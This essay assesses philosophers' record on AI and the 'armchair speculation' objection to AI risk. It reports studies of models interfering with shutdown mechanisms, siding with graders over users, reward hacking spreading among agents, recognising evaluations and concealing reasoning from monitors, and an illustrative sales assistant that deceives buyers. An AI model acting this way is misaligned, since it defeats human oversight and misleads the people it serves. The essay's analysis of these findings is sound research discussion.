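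In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is what one would expect if thoughts are built from parts according to rules, but a neural network might learn to represent one of these thoughts without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks don't explain why human thought always has this pattern, unless they merely implement a system of symbols and rules. This is a claim about what explains human thought, though people can easily mistake it for a forecast.

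Language models handle both sentences easily, but Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why human minds work this way, and never said that a network couldn't learn to handle both. To answer them, someone would have to look inside a network, not just at its output, and show how it produces the pattern without implementing rules for symbols. The success of language models does count against the stronger view that neural networks could never master the structure of language.

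The arguments of Lucas, Searle, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are therefore weak evidence of how well philosophers make forecasts, though the arguments may still be right or wrong about minds.

### Testing the warnings

Philosophers who warned about AI would probably end up with a better record than those who made claims about its limits, even if both groups had equally good judgment. This is because a single example can confirm a warning that some AI system will misbehave or refute a claim that no digital computer will ever do something.

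To allow for this, it helps to separate what could happen from what is likely. Armstrong and colleagues do so for Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. They think it almost certain that such tendencies *could* emerge, but say that showing they very likely *would* requires further assumptions. For example, people can reason about means and ends, yet many turn down power and some avoid improving themselves.

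Omohundro's own example was a superintelligent chess machine that seeks resources to play better chess. Ordinary chess programs aren't a fair test of his argument. They have been far better than any human for years without seeking resources, but they evaluate only moves on the board. His argument applies to machines that can make plans about the world, and researchers have only recently had such systems to study.

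Philosophers warned that a system trained to pursue a stated goal might learn something its developers didn't intend. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields helped against the monsters, but the system kept collecting shields even where there were no monsters.

Researchers have since found something similar in much more capable models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. When the model believed that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things, later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to please whatever scores it. It doesn't show that models behave this way to the same extent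 after safety training.

The general warning is therefore correct, but one popular version of it has been less accurate. In stories about genies and King Midas, a wish ends in disaster because someone takes it too literally. Current language models usually understand what people mean by an ordinary request, and when they exploit a flaw in a test, they often do so despite understanding what the developers wanted.

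**Self-preservation.** In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task. Some did this even when instructed not to. This fits the reasoning behind the warning about self-preservation rather well, since being shut down would have stopped the models from finishing.

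But how often the models resisted depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which we wouldn't expect if they had a firm drive to survive. Language models have also learned from a great deal of fiction in which machines refuse to be switched off. If they were imitating it, the warning would have predicted the right behavior for the wrong reason. The experiments also used artificial tasks, so we can learn little from them about how often models would resist in ordinary use.

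**Strategic behavior under observation.** Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that can tell when people are testing it, can hide what it is doing, and has a goal worth hiding. There is evidence for the first two. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to.

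A model's ability to conceal something on request isn't evidence that it has a secret plan. None of these studies found a model that had hidden a long-term goal throughout its training and then acted on it once strong enough, or one that had taken lasting power from people.

The evaluation group METR (October 2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the absence of a treacherous turn so far is only weak evidence against the warning, because the warning was that AI systems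 would cooperate while they were weak.

### What the warnings missed

Philosophers who wrote about AI risk before 2015 mostly imagined a single machine with one fixed goal, such as making paperclips. Some of the behavior that researchers now study looks more like bad habits spreading through an office. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

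The classic stories also left out that an AI might write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers, as many current models do. A monitor can often catch a bad plan by reading that reasoning. Bostrom imagined a system that never slips up, but real models have given themselves away many times. The UK institute's findings suggest that the advantage of reading a model's reasoning is shrinking, and the institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

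Philosophers don't deserve all the credit for the warnings that came true, since Wiener and Omohundro gave the main ones first. The record supports the argument for AI risk more clearly than it supports the idea that philosophers have special foresight.

### Philosophers who redrew the line

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed the views of 16 philosophy scholars and students as AI improved, questioning them each year from 2023 to 2025. The participants also suggested philosophical questions that they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI. Eleven philosophers with doctorates answered one question each, and a current OpenAI model answered every question. The participants then rated the answers, without knowing who had written them, on a five-point scale they had designed together.

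| Year | Model | Average rating of AI answers | Average rating of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI was ahead on all six qualities the participants rated, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6).

In interviews, the same people became more certain that AI couldn't really do philosophy. In 2023 many dismissed it outright, and one called it "a sophisticated parrot". A year later most accepted it as a useful assistant. By 2025 they argued that real philosophy requires things a machine can't have, such as a body, experience of suffering, or a commitment to how one lives. Justin Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) quotes the published version of the study, which concludes that participants "sharpened the boundaries" around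 genuine philosophical thinking as they came to recognize what AI could do.

Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, considers whether this is defensive goalpost-moving or, as the researchers suggest, a useful rethinking of what philosophy is. He suspects a little of both. The scoring rules help to separate the two. Some participants said that AI lacked originality. That is a claim about its answers, and their group's own blind ratings counted against it. The claim that AI lacks lived experience is about something the answers can't reveal, so the ratings don't test it. Someone who gives up the first claim and relies more on the second may be right, but should admit that the first one failed.

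One participant proposed a test that falls in between. He said a profound answer challenges the assumptions behind a question, while AI always works within the framework it is given. Raters could check this by marking which answers challenge a premise, although the study didn't ask them to.

The numbers are shaky. A few participants missed later rounds, each year's human average came from only 11 answers, and Meng and colleagues report no statistical tests of the differences. The raters included undergraduates, who may have preferred clear and orderly answers to deeper ones. Still, the questions and standards were the participants' own, which makes the result harder for them to dismiss.

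### The record as of December 2026

| Claim | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No chess program can play amateur chess (Dreyfus, 1965) | Report on performance at the time | Probably true when he wrote it; out of date by 1967 |
| Explicit rules can't capture everyday understanding of context (Dreyfus) | Performance of one method | Largely right |
| Digital computers can't master natural language and will make little progress in chess or hard mathematics (Dreyfus) | Performance | Wrong |
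| A mind can't be a machine (Lucas, 1961) | What minds are in principle | Still disputed; AI proofs don't settle it, but count against practical limits drawn from it |
| Running a program isn't enough for understanding (Searle, 1980) | Unobservable | Still disputed; fluent AI doesn't settle it |
| Neural networks don't explain the structure of human thought (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Explanation of the human mind | Still disputed; language models count only against the stronger claim that networks can't master language |
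| Training can produce goals that developers didn't intend | Performance | Confirmed, though models rarely misread ordinary requests as a literal-minded genie would |
| AI systems will resist being shut down | Performance | Partly matched: some models do so in tests, depending on the wording |
| AI systems will behave strategically when people observe them | Performance | Partly matched: models increasingly recognize tests and can conceal their reasoning |
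| A system will hide a hostile goal until it is strong enough to take over | Performance, conditional on great ability | Not seen; current models may be too weak to test it |
| AI can't produce original philosophy (some of the 16 scholars) | Performance | Contradicted by the group's own blind ratings, in a very small study |

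## When "armchair speculation" is a fair objection

Many people who dismiss the case for AI risk object to the kind of argument it is without saying which premise is wrong. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, did this in an essay published on June 6, 2023, on the website of his investment firm, a16z, where he called the idea that AI might develop motives to kill people "a superstitious handwave". Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out".

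Six weeks later, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, made a calmer version of the complaint. It called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario that depends on dubious assumptions". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described published estimates of the risk as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

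People who call an argument "armchair speculation" may be making any of four objections, and different things follow from each:

| Objection | What follows if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The claim came from philosophers | Nothing about whether it is true, though their word may deserve little weight |
| Nobody can test the claim | Nobody should be very confident about it, including people who reject it |
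| The method behind the claim often goes wrong | The argument should change a reader's beliefs less |
| Worrying about it distracts from present harms | People may have reason to spend less time and money on it, even if it is true |

### Where a claim comes from

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on whether it is true. August Kekulé, a 19th-century chemist, said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Rejecting the structure for that reason would have been a mistake, because chemists could test it, and their evidence supported it.

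The origin of a claim does matter to someone who has no other evidence about it. If Kekulé had offered only his dream as evidence, other chemists should have largely ignored the dream. He could easily have dreamed of a ring whether or not benzene was one, so the dream's likelihood ratio would have been close to 1. But the weakness of his evidence would not have been a reason to think benzene wasn't a ring.

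It is therefore a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because philosophers thought of it. Philosophers' mixed record on AI is a reasonable ground for not taking their word for a claim, but not for dismissing an argument that readers can check for themselves.

Andreessen seems to recognize this, since he says that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that we should consider their arguments on the merits. Yet he goes on to suggest that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their work seem important, that some safety researchers earn their living by raising alarm, and that others belong to something like an apocalypse cult. A safety researcher's salary is a fair reason to give their bare opinion less weight, and a technology investor's holdings are an equally fair reason to discount his, but neither is evidence about what a machine would do.

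### Claims that nobody can test

Andreessen's main objection is about evidence. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asks. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He made the same objection on a podcast hosted by Lex Fridman, and Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, broke it down into premises. They used language models to extract the reasoning of the podcast's guests and to supply any unstated premises it needed. In the version they revised in September 2026, his argument runs roughly as follows:

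1. Arguments that AI poses an existential risk offer no testable hypotheses or predictive models, and nothing could prove them false.
2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation, not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. (Unstated.)
5. The arguments also contradict themselves. They imagine a machine that could destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule would lead it astray.
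6. An argument that contradicts itself can't be sound science. (Unstated.)
7. So these arguments are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Truong and colleagues don't judge whether the premises are true, and Andreessen might not accept the ones the language models supplied. But the list makes the argument much easier to assess.

The first premise is too sweeping. Truong and colleagues compare Andreessen's argument with one that Yudkowsky gave on the same podcast, which includes these steps: developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet; a capable enough system could find security flaws and escape through them; and after escaping, it could improve itself unobserved until it was able to kill everyone. Anyone who knows how a company trains its models can check the first step. Researchers can test whether current models find security flaws and use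 them to escape from simulated environments, but nobody can safely test the last step. Andreessen's question is a good one to ask about each step, but the answer varies.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise alone. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether an all-out nuclear war would end civilization, but people still have good reason to worry about one. As for the fifth premise, a machine could understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else, so there is no contradiction in a machine being both very capable and badly behaved.

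The third and fourth premises are harder to assess, because whether a claim is extraordinary depends on how likely it seemed before anyone argued for it. Andreessen assumes that an AI catastrophe seemed very unlikely, and he would need to defend that assumption.

### How much to discount an unreliable argument

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the method. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can use records of similar drivers' accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. The third way is personal judgment, which differs enormously between people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction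 by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Forecasters' track records can't show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. If one forecaster always gave the true probability of an event, and another did the same but never went below 1%, the second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

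Suppose a reader accepts all this and distrusts the argument for AI risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a rule for working out what the reader should then believe. If *X* is the catastrophe, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

For illustration, take an argument that yields a 10% chance of catastrophe. The reader thinks there is only a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it weren't. This 1% is the reader's fallback figure. The overall risk is then:

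0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.028

The reader should put the risk at 2.8%, which is much lower than 10% but nearly three times the fallback of 1%. If the reader's trust in the argument dropped from 20% to 5%, the figure would be about 1.5%, and with no trust at all it would be 1%. A critic who shows that an argument is worthless has therefore shown only that people should believe what they would have believed without it, not that the risk is zero.

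The fallback figure is hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate what the risk would be if the model were wrong. They say this about people who produce high estimates, but it is equally a problem for someone whose fallback is close to zero. The tournament's estimates don't solve it. Using the forecasters' 0.38% as the fallback would give 2.3% in the example, and using the AI experts' 3% would give 4.4%. But the participants had already heard arguments for AI risk, so using their estimates may count the same argument twice.

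Assuming a very low risk if the argument is unsound doesn't remove the overall risk either. If the reader gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound, the overall risk is still at least 2%. Someone who puts the overall risk at one in a million must give the argument at most a one in 100,000 chance of being sound, which is a lot of confidence on a question with so little evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject, and that a guess about extinction doesn't provide one. They could be right even if 2.8% is the best available estimate, because what a person should believe and what a government may impose are separate questions. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied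 that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk isn't in a good position to say what would raise it.

### Does the worry distract from present harms?

Richards and colleagues oppose making extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because governments can pass only so many laws each year and researchers can't study everything. They don't want research on extinction risks to stop, but they would prefer more attention to mass surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. They point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, and that societies spend little on preventing this because it is so improbable.

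They compare the case for AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any nonzero chance of it outweighs every other problem. This is a good objection to anyone who reasons that way, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the chance is 3%, since people take precautions against ordinary risks much smaller than that.

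The distraction objection can't show that the danger is unreal, because a real danger could still take attention away from other problems. But people can investigate whether it does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it attracts investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to steer legislation the same way. The paper finds little evidence for any of these. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. In 2024 California's governor signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. An analysis cited in the paper found that public interest in the present harms of AI had held steady or grown.

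These examples weaken the objection, but they can't show what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. Interest in present harms might have grown faster. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That affiliation is a reason to check whether the paper left out examples that favor the critics, but ignoring the evidence because of it would be the genetic fallacy.

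Swoboda and colleagues also consider the argument that AI could cause extinction only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so people should work on those failings rather than put much effort into studying AI takeovers. They reply that people might have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. And if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the argument's premise is true but uninformative. Armchair methods are well suited to assessing this reply, because it concerns whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

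### Confident denials are often armchair claims too

Andreessen says that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive. He offers no test of this, and adds that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent, whether or not we call winning its goal.

Richards and colleagues argue more carefully. They say that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI today does none of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity and computer chips. A superintelligent machine would presumably recognize this and preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They therefore think AI and people are far more likely to cooperate than compete. AI would stop needing people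 only in a fully automated economy, and the long path to one would give people many chances to intervene.

This is also speculation about a machine that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor reject past extinctions as a guide to AI risk because they provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the history of extinctions can't show that AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

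Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would use their chances to intervene well. Before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, people would have to recognize the danger and agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested. That supports their doubt, but one rejected proposal doesn't show how companies would respond to a clearer threat. Once someone has built such a machine, Swoboda and colleagues think it could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself. They base this mostly on a definition of superintelligence as greatly exceeding human abilities in almost every area. But a machine could be far better than people at hacking and still fail to break into a particular system, so this part of their reply is as speculative as the argument they are answering.

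Computer scientists speculate too. Truong and colleagues compared the podcast interviews of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks that people can manage the risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that controlling superintelligent AI permanently is impossible. They traced the disagreement to three questions:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones?
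- People have found countermeasures to earlier technological threats. Does this tell us anything about a threat that allows no second chance?

Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about how a future technology will behave, and hardly at all about values or what AI can do now. Neither has direct evidence of that future behavior, so "armchair speculation" is as good a reason to distrust LeCun as it is to distrust Yampolskiy.

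The soundness rule also applies to reassuring arguments. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, and a reader is 99% sure that the argument is sound but would put the risk at 1% if it were not. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times what the argument implies. Almost all of that risk comes from the small chance that the argument is wrong.

### Long chains and missing data

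The objection is strongest against long chains of untested premises, which seem more secure than they are. If an argument has six steps that must all be true, and each seems 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion seems about 26% likely. If the author is overconfident and each step is really only 60% likely, the conclusion's chance is less than 5%. A fairly modest error about each step has made the conclusion seem more than five times as likely as it is.

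Engineers face the same problem, but they can test one part of a design before they build the next, so they catch many errors early. Someone who reasons from one untested premise to another gets no such correction. Each step still seems plausible when they return to it, and discussing the argument with people who already accept it may only make it more familiar. Carlsmith noted that multiplying the steps' probabilities can underestimate the probability of the conclusion, but that is no reason to be confident in the steps.

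Defenders can reply that an unprecedented disaster offers no direct data, so insisting on such data means waiting until the disaster has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act on it. This is a good reason to pay attention to weak evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

It also doesn't excuse anyone from testing the parts of an argument that they can test. No one has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists have counted smaller impacts and used nuclear test data to estimate how large an explosion would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Researchers have also begun to test parts of the case for AI risk, such as the warning about shutdown. An author who says which results would weaken that case, and lowers their estimate of the risk when those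 results come in, has partly answered the charge of armchair speculation. A critic who makes that charge should specify which step lacks evidence, what they would believe about the risk without the argument, and why.

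## Clarifying concepts as what philosophers contribute

Dividing "armchair speculation" into four objections helps a critic say what is wrong with an argument and stops a defender from answering a different complaint, though it doesn't show how dangerous AI is. On a modest view of philosophical expertise, philosophers mainly contribute this kind of conceptual clarification, which means separating the meanings of a term and showing what each commits its user to. This view doesn't require them to know the answers to the big questions. Mintz-Woo's weak moral experts clarify moral theories in a similar way.

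Disagreement among philosophers is less of a problem for this view than for more ambitious ones. The two sides in Newcomb's problem can't both be right about whether to take both boxes, but they can agree that one side asks what a choice will cause and the other asks what it is evidence of. Readers can also check many distinctions without trusting the philosopher. For example, one case of somebody wanting something harmful is enough to show that what people want is not the same as what is good for them.

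Some distinctions are less well established. Philosophers of Cohen's generation at Oxford and Harvard disagreed about whether any statement is true purely because of its meaning, and no single example could settle the question. The modest view works best where a distinction makes a visible difference to a case.

### One request and six targets

Developers often say that AI should do what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things this could mean. Suppose a designer who has to finish a job tonight tells an AI assistant, "Clear my inbox."

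| Target | What the assistant aims at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Deletes every message |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | Files the junk and keeps whatever needs a reply |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior shows she prefers | Keeps the sale offers, which she always opens, and hides her clinic's reminders, which she never opens |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Shows her an unread message in which the client moves the deadline to next week |
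| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Puts the clinic's reminder first, even if she would ignore it knowing all the facts |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Also keeps a plea from a former colleague who is taking the blame for her mistake, though answering could cost her money |

Gabriel finds a problem with every target for AI alignment. A person can intend something harmful. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behavior, and people who have had little may have learned to want little. Someone with full information may still want to hurt others, and stealing may be in a person's interest. Values can take all of this into account, but somebody has to choose which ones. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

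He also challenges the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem and then add whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward. That is much closer to utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total happiness, than to a theory on which individuals have rights that no gain in total happiness can outweigh. The training method may therefore limit which values developers can give a system.

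Other researchers have used the list. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a machine learning paper, criticizes the field for often confusing these targets and matches some of them to techniques. For example, inferring a person's goals from their behavior aims at revealed preferences, while correcting for their cognitive biases is closer to aiming at informed preferences. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) uses Gabriel's distinctions to compare possible goals and chooses human values as its goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses them to criticize systems that give users whatever their clicks suggest they want, but Gabriel was its lead author, so it is not independent evidence of his influence.

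These papers show that the distinctions changed how some researchers describe their work, but they are weaker evidence that anyone built a different system as a result. The machine learning paper, for instance, is largely neutral about which target its mathematics should represent.

### Counting deceptive answers

Definitions can have a more direct effect on research when they determine what a test counts. Imagine that a car dealer's AI assistant has notes on every car and answers 100 questions from buyers:

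- 70 answers are accurate and suitably cautious.
- 10 are accurate but more confident than the notes justify.
- 8 are confident but false, because the model made a mistake.
- 5 are true but leave out a fault recorded in the notes, in order to sell the car.
- 4 are false although the notes give the truth, again in order to sell the car.
- 3 are false in the same way, but the model's written reasoning treats the conversation as a made-up exercise in which it has to play a dishonest dealer.

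How many of these answers count as deceptive depends on the definition. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) initially defined deception as output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading, and lacks transparency, for instance by not acknowledging uncertainty. It deliberately took no position on what the model believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used a stricter definition, which required a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *AI Deception* (2025) discusses a third definition, which equates deceiving with issuing a false proposition.

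| Definition | Deceptive answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three features in *The Secret Agenda* | 30 |
| All three features together | 7 |
| A false statement | 15 |
| A deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false | 9, or 12 if playing a part counts |

The same assistant could thus have a deception rate of 7% or 30%, depending on whether an answer needs all three features or only one to count as deceptive. Counting false statements instead would include eight honest mistakes and miss the five answers that mislead buyers without containing a false statement.

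The best definition depends on the purpose. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a broad definition by Peter Park and colleagues, on which deception is systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. It doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or goals. If training had rewarded sales, and all eight mistakes happened to make the car sound better, this definition might count them too, bringing the total to 20. A buyer would want to know about all 20. Someone trying to repair the assistant would also need to know which were mistakes, because better information might correct those but wouldn't remove a tendency to mislead.

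The stricter definition is also harder to apply, because researchers have to infer what a real model considers false and what it is trying to achieve.

Philosophers worked on several of these distinctions long before language models existed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that their work can help researchers who study what happens inside AI systems. For example, lying typically involves stating something the speaker doesn't believe, while a footballer's feint deceives without stating anything. A researcher who trained a lie detector only on true and false statements might end up detecting mistakes instead of lies.

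The last three answers in the example reflect a real difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) examined MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, and asked whether some of its prompts lead a model to play a deceptive character without intending to mislead anyone. When asked how plausible the prompts were, larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing, and models often guessed that an AI researcher was responsible for them. This doesn't settle whether the answers are deceptive, since a model could recognize a test and still try to mislead the people running it. But the conceptual question led researchers to collect evidence that affects how people should interpret MASK results.

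### Drafting a constitution for Claude

Philosophers have also written text that a company uses to train its models. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behavior it wants from its model Claude. Askell and Carlsmith, the lead authors, are both philosophers, and they credit several Claude models among their co-authors. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible responses. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but otherwise relies more on explained principles than on rigid rules.

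In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane cites an example from the constitution that shows why it might matter whether a model follows a rule or understands the reasons for it. If developers tell a model always to give distressed users a fixed list of support services, it will list them even when they are useless to the person asking. Worse, it may infer that it is the kind of agent that follows a procedure instead of paying attention to the person. Askell and her colleagues are betting that a model that has learned the reasons for a principle will apply it better in unforeseen situations.

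There is some evidence that the text affected the models. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its instructions. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. A model could reproduce a document without behaving as it describes. Keohane is confident that the constitution changes what Claude does, but noted in August that Anthropic had not disclosed how much or how reliably.

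The constitutional lawyer Aziz Huq objects that companies use words such as "constitution", which suggest public accountability, without the mechanisms that give those words their meaning. Keohane agrees, and adds that no court enforces Claude's constitution and that Anthropic can revise it. But he thinks this doesn't change the constitution's effect on the model. He also mentions that Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That decision is evidence about the company's conduct, but it doesn't show whether careful drafting changes a model's behavior.

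Observers disagree about what kind of philosophy the document contains. Keohane calls the attempt to teach reasons Aristotelian. In WEKU's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the subject for The Economist, takes Claude's insistence on honesty as a sign of deontology, or duty-based ethics. The drafting could still be useful if both labels are wrong, because its usefulness depends on whether the model gives better answers to the distressed user.

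### How much philosophy alignment needs

In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks whether developers have to solve philosophical problems before they can align AI. He answers that AI systems will need to do some philosophy well, but that nobody has to solve ethics first. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

His argument for the first half goes roughly as follows:

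1. Philosophers often work out how to extend a concept from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, as when they ask whether Gettier's Smith has knowledge.
2. Developers want AI systems to act on concepts such as honesty and harm.
3. These systems will face situations unlike those in their training or in ordinary human life, and sometimes they won't be able to ask people what to do.
4. So they will have to extend the concepts themselves, in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

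Carlsmith calls this "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to do some of it. People considering whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable may care that an answer develops *their* values, even if other ways of developing those values are equally rational. He expects very advanced AI systems to be capable of such reasoning, but thinks it will be harder to make them disposed to use it.

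He gives several reasons why this doesn't require solving ethics. Developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and don't seize control, not for a perfect ruler of the universe whose values must be exactly right. The worst behavior, such as killing everyone, is easy to recognize as bad without sophisticated philosophy. A system that is unsure about a hard case can often ask. Many mistakes are also survivable, since people constantly get questions about honesty or fairness wrong without disaster. Finally, using a concept to limit what a system does requires less precision than having the system maximize it. A machine that tried to be as honest as possible might pursue some bizarre borderline case of honesty, while one that merely avoids dishonesty has less reason to.

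Manipulation is his main exception. People have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a system that could predict exactly how someone would react to every sentence would face this question constantly. Asking people might not help, because if the system knows that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, it chooses the answer when it chooses the wording. The experiments with the "die" and "saved" wordings show that this can happen even with philosophers.

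Carlsmith lists lying about one's motives among the behaviors that are easy to recognize as bad. That is true of clear cases, but the dispute over MASK suggests that researchers can't always agree on whether a model has lied. Carlsmith admits that honesty may raise some of the same problems as manipulation.

A reader of the essay objected that philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, and that developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce every tradition. Carlsmith had compared "whose philosophy?" to "aligned to whom?", and took no strong position on either question. The comparison makes the problem clearer, but a developer still has to decide whose philosophy to use. Carlsmith also concedes that ethics never provides the kind of feedback that lets forecasters correct their mistakes. He suggests training systems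 on excellent examples of people applying concepts to new cases, but someone would have to judge which examples are excellent.

### Philosophers on the payroll

AI companies employ a growing number of people who could do this work. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) and several other sources give names:

| Organization | Philosophers | Work or background |
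|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith | Lead authors of Claude's constitution |
| Anthropic | Ben Levinstein | Left a tenured post at the University of Illinois |
| Anthropic | Harvey Lederman | Alignment and character; announced in July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Iason Gabriel | Ethics and alignment, since 2017 |
| Google DeepMind | Henry Shevlin | Job title "Philosopher", from May 2026; machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, readiness for human-level AI |
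| Google DeepMind | Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini, Julia Haas | Roles not listed |
| Meta | Lisa Miracchi Titus | AI policy; also left a tenured post |

Others work as consultants. The philosopher Samuel Elgin described giving a model a moral dilemma, attacking the weak points in its argument, and writing a report for the company on how well it reasoned. This is close to what philosophers are good at, on the modest view.

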